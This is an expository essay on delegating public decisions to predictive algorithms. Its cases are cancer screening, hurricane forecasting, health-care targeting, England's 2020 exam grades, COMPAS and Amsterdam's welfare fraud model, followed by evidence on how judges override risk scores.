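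This simulation has better evidence behind it than the one for bail, since injuries become known whether or not an inspector has visited. But the injury records come from employers. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules, and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. A machine-learning model trained on the same records could repeat those mistakes. Workers at sites that OSHA does not inspect would bear the consequences, as they do under any method of choosing.

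### Cancer screening: one reader or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme, although very few of the women screened have cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need both readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

The system gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read each scan scoring 1 to 9 and two read each scan scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. The trial therefore delegated the choice between one reader and two entirely to the system, but used its marks only as advice.

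This arrangement accounts for nearly all of the reduction in radiologists' work. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, so radiologists did about 110 readings for every 100 scans instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial measured a 44.2% reduction, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

Radiologists with AI support also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 without it (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In that analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm, meaning the clinic called them back and found no cancer.

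Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. This was the main outcome in the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

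News reports described this as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial was designed to test only whether AI support was worse than double reading by more than a preset margin, and it was not. That result is still valuable because the method needs little more than half the reading time.

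The trial did find a significant rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. It was 73.8% with double reading and 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, according to epocrates and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The rates above give almost the same figures:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%, and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74.0%.

Most of this increase in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or never. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel considers a sign of benefit.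 Longer follow-up would show how many of the women benefited from earlier treatment.

Results elsewhere depend on how a programme uses the system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and the number of cancers found was about the same (a ratio of 1.04). In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the German programme's study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, but the study did not assign women at random.

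In both groups, some women still had a cancer missed or were recalled needlessly. With AI support, only one person reads a low-scoring scan, even if it contains a cancer. The trial showed that this did not raise the overall number of missed cancers, but it did not test whether radiologists gradually lose skill when they work with such a system.

### Weather: scoring every forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every tropical storm in its area every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's actual path, measure how far off each forecast position was, and publish the results, including the failures. In 2025, two-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles (about 99 km), narrowly missing the official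 target of 52 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill, which compares a forecast with a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error.

The baseline forecast of a storm's track uses the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms, but nothing about the state of the atmosphere. A forecast with no error has a skill of 100%, and one no better than the baseline has a skill of zero.

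Forecasters have long relied on physics-based models, which start from current conditions and solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Machine-learning models start from the same conditions but use patterns learned from decades of past weather, and they run much faster. The National Hurricane Center first used such models in its daily work in 2025, after testing them with outside partners, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). The models' output is advisory, and a human specialist writes the official forecast.

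The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. Every method in a row covers the same set of forecasts.

| Region and time ahead | Baseline | US physics model (GFS) | Official forecast | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 88.8 | 46.0 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 293.5 | 128.6 | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 428.8 | 362.3 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 71.6 | 30.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
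| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 230.9 | 78.2 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 403.7 | 159.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, these errors give a skill of 56% for the US physics model, 72% for the official forecast and 77% for DeepMind's model. DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The five-day figures are less certain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific.

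The official forecasters could often see DeepMind's output, so the table does not compare people working alone with a machine. Their track forecasts would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model, but it was the model's first season and they had little evidence of its accuracy. Hogsett, then the Center's science officer, said the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model, but the Center's own figures show that this was false for 2025 track forecasts at most lead times.

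DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October. The Atlantic had only one hurricane in 2026, so most of the season's hurricanes were in the Pacific. The accuracy figures are preliminary, and James Franklin, the former branch chief at the Center who compiled them, is also a co-author of DeepMind's own study, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's summary (2026), that study found the model's three-day forecasts as good as the two-day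 forecasts of earlier models.

Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October. Lowry cites an analysis in which the main European and US physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. An error of a day could leave people on the road when the storm arrives.

People also need forecasts to be steady, which average error does not measure. DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but they swung back and forth while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

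Forecasts of wind speed are weaker. The Center's average error two days ahead in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots in 2025, against a target of 10, partly because many storms strengthened very quickly. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast. Official forecasts predicted more cases of rapid strengthening between 2023 and 2025 than the models available at the time. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill for wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

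The Center also uses its past errors to tell the public how uncertain a forecast is. The cone on its maps consists of circles sized to contain two-thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years. In the other third of cases the storm's centre falls outside the circle, so people just beyond the edge of the cone still face a substantial risk.

### Does quick feedback explain the gains?

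Delegation seems to work well when outcomes appear quickly, somebody counts the errors, and somebody can change the system, as in hurricane track forecasting. Over about two decades, the National Hurricane Center's track errors for forecasts one to three days ahead fell by about 75%. Much of that improvement came before the new AI models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found record accuracy at every lead time for track forecasts in the 2024 Atlantic season.

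Seasonal forecasters get feedback only once a year, whereas the Center issued 240 Atlantic storm forecasts in 2025 and could check most of them at several points within five days. Colorado State University predicted in August 2026 that Atlantic storm activity would be 41% of average, and it came to 16%, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). Slow feedback only partly explains such errors, since months of weather are also harder to predict than days.

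The other cases fit less well.

| Case | When the outcome appears | Errors that are hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane tracks | Within five days | Few |
| Breast screening | At screening, or up to two years later | Cancers that would never have caused harm |
| Lending | Months or years later | Refused applicants who would have repaid |
| Workplace inspection | Over five years | Injuries that employers do not report |

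Computers greatly reduced the workload of cancer screening, but the most important outcome took two years to appear. The randomised trial made up for this delay by counting errors in both groups before the method spread. Lenders made large profits from credit scoring but counted only one kind of error, the loans that failed. They have a strong incentive to reduce those failures and much less reason to look for good customers among the people they refused.

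Inspection is the clearest exception. Feedback was slow and OSHA had not adopted the formula, yet in simulation it doubled the number of injuries prevented, the largest proportional gain of all. The simulated gains in bail were also large. This may be because feedback trains people too. Hurricane forecasters see their errors within days, and a system has to be very good to beat them. Officials who rarely learn how their decisions turned out may leave more room for improvement, but their institutions are also less likely to notice if a new system fails.

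Quick feedback may therefore matter more for achieving and keeping a gain than for how large the gain could be. It does not guarantee success, since some firms' pricing models have failed even though the market soon exposed their errors. These four cases also cannot show how often delegation succeeds, because only institutions that measured their results could be included. Where feedback is slow or one-sided, an institution can create some by making a small share of its decisions at random, as OSHA did when choosing some of its inspections.

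## Choosing what the system should predict

New York's bail law specified that the outcome to predict was whether a defendant would return to court. Most public aims are vaguer. A health service wants to help the patients who need it most, but no database records need directly, so the system's builders must choose a recorded quantity, called a proxy target, to stand in for it. A system can predict its proxy target very accurately and still serve the original aim badly.

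### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial algorithms help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

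The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, the next year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia.

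The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. People who receive less care cost less, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill they are. The developer had reasons to choose cost, since sicker patients do cost more on average and the industry judged such tools by how well they predicted it.

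To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no formula can fully predict. For a more practical test, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different targets.

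| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected under the new target accounted for more of the illness but less of the total cost, which matters to a hospital that hopes to save money.

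Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health and cost, which cut the bias by 84% in the manufacturer's data.

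The number of places in a programme also affects inequality between groups. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analysed systems that serve the highest-ranked category first and work down. Suppose the top category holds 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the next holds 20 from A and 80 from B. With 150 places, and a lottery within the category where places run out, 90% of group A and 60% of group B get help. With 50 places, 40% of group A and 10% of group B do. The gap is 30 percentage points in both cases, but group A's members are 1.5 times as likely as group B's to get help in the first case and four times as likely in the second. A budget cut can therefore widen the relative gap between groups even if the formula stays the same.

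### High risk and useful intervention

Need was itself a stand-in for benefit. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most and assumed that these were the sickest. Workplace inspection raised the same problem, because a visit can prevent more injuries at the less dangerous of two factories.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in bail decisions. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested after release without cash bail, but not what the same defendant would do if the judge imposed it. A defendant could be rearrested under either decision, under neither, only without cash bail, or only with it.

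| Type of defendant | Released without cash bail | Given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

Cash bail prevents a rearrest only for "preventable" defendants. It causes one for "backlash" defendants, for example when someone loses a job because of time in jail. A risk score cannot separate "preventable" defendants from "hopeless" ones, whose rearrest bail would not prevent, because both would be rearrested after release.

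In an invented group of 100 defendants, 50 would be rearrested with or without cash bail, 10 only without it, 5 only with it, and 35 in neither case. Their risk of rearrest without bail is 60%. In a second group of 100, 5 would be rearrested either way, 25 only without bail, and 70 in neither case, so the risk is 30%. Cash bail for everyone would prevent a net 5 rearrests in the first group and 25 in the second. A court that followed the risk score would impose bail on the first group, where it prevents fewer rearrests.

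A triage score would estimate the probability of each type, and the court would attach a value to each decision for each type. It might count cash bail for a safe defendant as worse than cash bail that prevented a crime. Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because the same person is never both released and given cash bail. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by making the value of a decision the sum of two parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under the other decision. The average value then depends only on how likely rearrest is under each decision taken separately, which researchers can estimate from data on similar defendants.

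The estimate is sound only if the data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome. That is unusually plausible for the researchers' trial in Utah, because judges there decided without a hearing, from files that the researchers also had. Whether judges did better with the PSA in that trial depended on how much value was placed on each result. *Triage Score* offers a way to evaluate decisions but does not supply a score that is ready for courts to use.

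### England's exam grades in 2020

A target can also serve the institution's interest in consistency more than the person being judged. The British government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, but students in England still needed A-level grades to enter university. The government told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

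1. Each school sent the grade it expected each student to get, and a ranking of its students in each subject.
2. Ofqual looked up the school's past results in that subject, usually for three years.
3. It adjusted those results if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
4. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the school's ranking.
5. It adjusted grade boundaries to keep national results in line with the past.

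For each grade, the share of a school's students who would receive it was

*C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

*C* is the share of past students who got that grade. *q* is the share predicted from the 2020 students' earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for past students, and *r* is the proportion of the 2020 students whose earlier results were on record.

At a hypothetical school, 8% of past students got the top grade and 4% failed. If the earlier results of a new class of 25 match those of past students, *q* equals *p* and the class gets the same shares of grades. Before any national adjustment, the first two students on the list get the top grade and the last one fails, regardless of how good their work is or what grades their teachers expected.

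Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because a few past results are a poor guide to new ones. It used the teachers' grades alone for very small classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Teachers graded generously on average, so this helped students in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 results. No teachers' rankings existed for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. The test therefore showed how the method would perform if teachers ranked their students perfectly.

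When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Four days later, after protests, the government let students keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. This raised the share of grades in the top two bands to about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019.

That jump shows that the method had done what the government asked. Stable grades matter to universities and to students from other years, who compete for the same places and jobs. But an exam grade is supposed to measure what one student can do, and the national spread of grades can be correct while a great many students have the wrong grade.

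### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

People can agree on what a system should predict and still disagree about how its errors should be distributed between groups. COMPAS, which a company then called Northpointe sold to US courts, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Wisconsin's supreme court has allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing, with restrictions. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe replied that defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or White.

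Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they occur together. Four quantities describe how a score performs in any group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- *FNR*, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag;
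- *FPR*, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

They are always related by

*FPR* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* × (1 − *FNR*).

The formula follows from counting people. The reoffenders whom the score flags make up *p* × (1 − *FNR*) of the group. For each of them, the score also flags (1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV* people who do not reoffend. Dividing those false positives by all non-reoffenders, who make up 1 − *p* of the group, gives the false positive rate.

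Suppose a system predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people, with a positive predictive value (*PPV*) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (*FNR*) of 0.4 in both groups. Half of one group reoffend, compared with 30% of the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
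| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. No adjustment can make all three measures equal while the base rates differ, unless the score produces no false positives. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but that would make something else unequal.

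In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, those base rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

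The choice between the measures depends on what happens when someone is flagged. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the example serve an average of 4.8 extra months in the first group and 2.1 in the second. This difference is a strong reason to care about false-positive rates. Chouldechova points out that some agencies use risk scores to offer people support, in which case a false positive does much less harm.

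But an unequal false-positive rate does not by itself prove unequal treatment, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using it as a measure of fairness. Adding 500 obviously low-risk people to the first group would cut its false-positive rate from 40% to 20% without changing the score of anyone already in it.

Both measures also rely on the recorded outcome being accurate. Reoffending in these data usually means a new arrest or conviction, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with police resources. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate rises even if its members behave no differently. A score can then pass Northpointe's test perfectly while predicting both policing and crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on the police, such as missed court dates.

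### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

Amsterdam began developing a welfare system called Smart Check in 2019. The Netherlands was then facing a national scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits, and the city wanted to do better. Smart Check would screen welfare applications in place of a caseworker and decide which ones investigators should examine. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in more of them.

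The city took extensive precautions. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, left out gender, nationality and age, and used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city tested the system for bias and consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the council objected to the system as disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

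The model learned to predict "investigation worthiness" from about 3,400 past investigations. This label was a weak proxy for error or fraud. The city admitted that staff had applied it subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients.

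Lighthouse Reports obtained the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Chouldechova's formula explains the conflict. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation by the city's standard, compared with about 47% of the Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that both groups would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations.

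To do this, it changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The reweighting removed most of the gap on the test data but made the model worse for full-time parents.

The city then used the revised model on live applications from June to August 2023. The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city shelved the system that November.

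Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. It found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. The three-month pilot shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail it on new ones, though it cannot show that every such system would fail. The city learned this because it kept checking the model. It had also tested its caseworkers and found that they too wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

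### Should some decisions avoid prediction altogether?

One response to these cases is to choose better targets. Another is to keep computer predictions out of some decisions altogether. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chat program ELIZA, made a broader argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they could. In his view, a computer can calculate the best way to reach a stated goal, but deciding what matters in somebody's life requires an understanding that comes from living as a human being. By this reasoning, making COMPAS more accurate would not make it more acceptable as a judge.

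*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower case, against machine learning that predicts people's futures in order to make decisions about them. Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. They identify several flaws seen in the cases above, such as targets that do not match the aim and predictions that do not show which intervention would work. Because these flaws recur and better technology rarely removes them, Wang and colleagues would treat every such system as illegitimate by default, until its developer shows how it avoids them.

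The main reply is that human officials predict too, and less openly. A judge who sets bail is predicting what the defendant will do, even if no one writes down a number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge, like a court that uses a formula, can jail a high-risk defendant whom jail will not change. A formula's target is written down, so Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health algorithm and help correct it, whereas no one could have retrained thousands of doctors on a new target.

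This reply works well against Wang and colleagues where an official would otherwise make the same forecast unaided. Its claim about openness holds only if outsiders can examine the system, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the maker of COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works. The reply also does not address much of Weizenbaum's objection, which concerns who should decide rather than who predicts better.

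The strength of the objection depends on the purpose of the decision. Bail law requires courts to make a forecast. An exam grade is meant to record what a student has achieved, so a forecast based on other students' results is a poor substitute even when it is accurate on average. Welfare checks fall in between, because a city can do without predictions if it treats every applicant alike. Amsterdam did this until 2007 by sending staff to visit every applicant at home.

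## What officials do with a machine's recommendation

Courts and agencies that use predictions usually leave the final decision to a person, who can override the system's recommendation. The hope is that people will catch the machine's mistakes, but their review improves accuracy only if they override the right recommendations.

### When an override helps

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. An official overrides 100 of them. Overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error, and overriding a right one adds one. If the official picks cases at random, about 20 of the 100 recommendations will be wrong, and total errors will rise from 200 to about 260. If the official picks well and 60 of the 100 are wrong, errors will fall to 180.

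If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding a machine helps only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Officials can meet this standard without predicting better than the machine overall, but they must find a group of cases in which it errs unusually often. Oversight therefore becomes harder as systems improve. The error rate in those cases must be more than two and a half times the overall rate for a machine that is right 80% of the time, and more than ten times for one that is right 95% of the time.

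The break-even point moves when one error is worse than the other. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a false negative. Overriding a flag is worthwhile if the chance that the flag is wrong exceeds

*M* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, an official should dismiss a flag only when at least 80% sure that it is wrong. They should also act on an unflagged case when the chance that the machine missed something is above 20%.

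### Bail judges who override a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures how well judges choose when to override a pretrial risk score in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the US to introduce one. It compares the misconduct rate of each judge's released defendants, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill at prediction from leniency, since a judge may override the score simply to be more lenient or more strict.

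The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to address the selective labels problem. Among defendants below a given risk score, they compared misconduct under strict and lenient judges, then extended the trend to a judge who would release them all.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm were no more lenient or experienced than the rest, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

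The better and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on file, so they probably differed in how they used private information. To check this, Angelova and colleagues modelled the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges knew something useful that the file left out.

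The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. This part of the evidence is only suggestive, but it points to things courts could teach judges.

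### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The mid-Atlantic study compared judges with an algorithm they could all see. Randomised trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and four Utah counties tested what changes when a judge sees the PSA. The table combines the Wisconsin results of Ben-Michael and colleagues with those of Imai and colleagues, who analysed 9,855 cases in Utah. The figures are shares of all cases in each half of each trial.

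| | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA recommended against release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

The judge in Wisconsin was more lenient than the recommendations and the judges in Utah were much harsher, yet seeing the PSA reduced disagreement with its recommendations by about six percentage points in both places. In Utah, judges who did not see the PSA set cash bail for about 80% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and judges who saw it still did so for about 72%.

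In the Wisconsin data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge made either kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the best rule for deciding when to show the PSA. Their rule would show it only for defendants with high scores on every measure, and would cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

The final report on the whole Wisconsin trial reached a similar result, according to its summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the court saw the PSA, and courts mostly set bail of $500 or less instead. But the share of all defendants accused of new crimes was nearly the same, at 28% when the court saw the PSA and 27% when it did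 not, and the trial found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities either.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Or bail may have made little difference to behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if the court imposed it. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could have prevented few crimes.

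The Utah judges may have had some reason for their harshness. Their files included the arresting officer's sworn account, which the PSA does not use. In the half of the trial without the PSA, among defendants it would have recommended releasing, 14.0% of those given cash bail were later rearrested, compared with 9.8% of those the judges released. This raw comparison does not separate the judges' skill from the effects of bail itself.

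### Overrides that serve another aim

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that makes the prediction worse is a mistake, but judges passing sentence may have other aims. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that courts diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores.

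The score still affected sentencing. Defendants just inside the cut-off for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But total incarceration did not change, because longer sentences for high-risk defendants cancelled out shorter ones for low-risk defendants. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

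Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 15 points. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young. Anyone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance will count many of these overrides as successes, even though they made the court's forecasts worse.

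This makes the simulated gains from replacing bail judges with a formula harder to interpret. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges, too, are reluctant to jail young people, and that researchers have mistaken some of that reluctance for bad prediction.

### A recommendation shifts the blame

The public sees a bail judge's mistake only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem). An official recommendation changes who is blamed for the mistakes the public sees.

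Kentucky offers a rare chance to separate this effect from the effect of the forecast, because a new law there added a recommendation without changing the risk calculation. As *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains, judges already knew whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the law recommended that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and it made no recommendation for the rest. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but in the months before the law judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

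*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored, so part of any change could have come from the risk level rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the others. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

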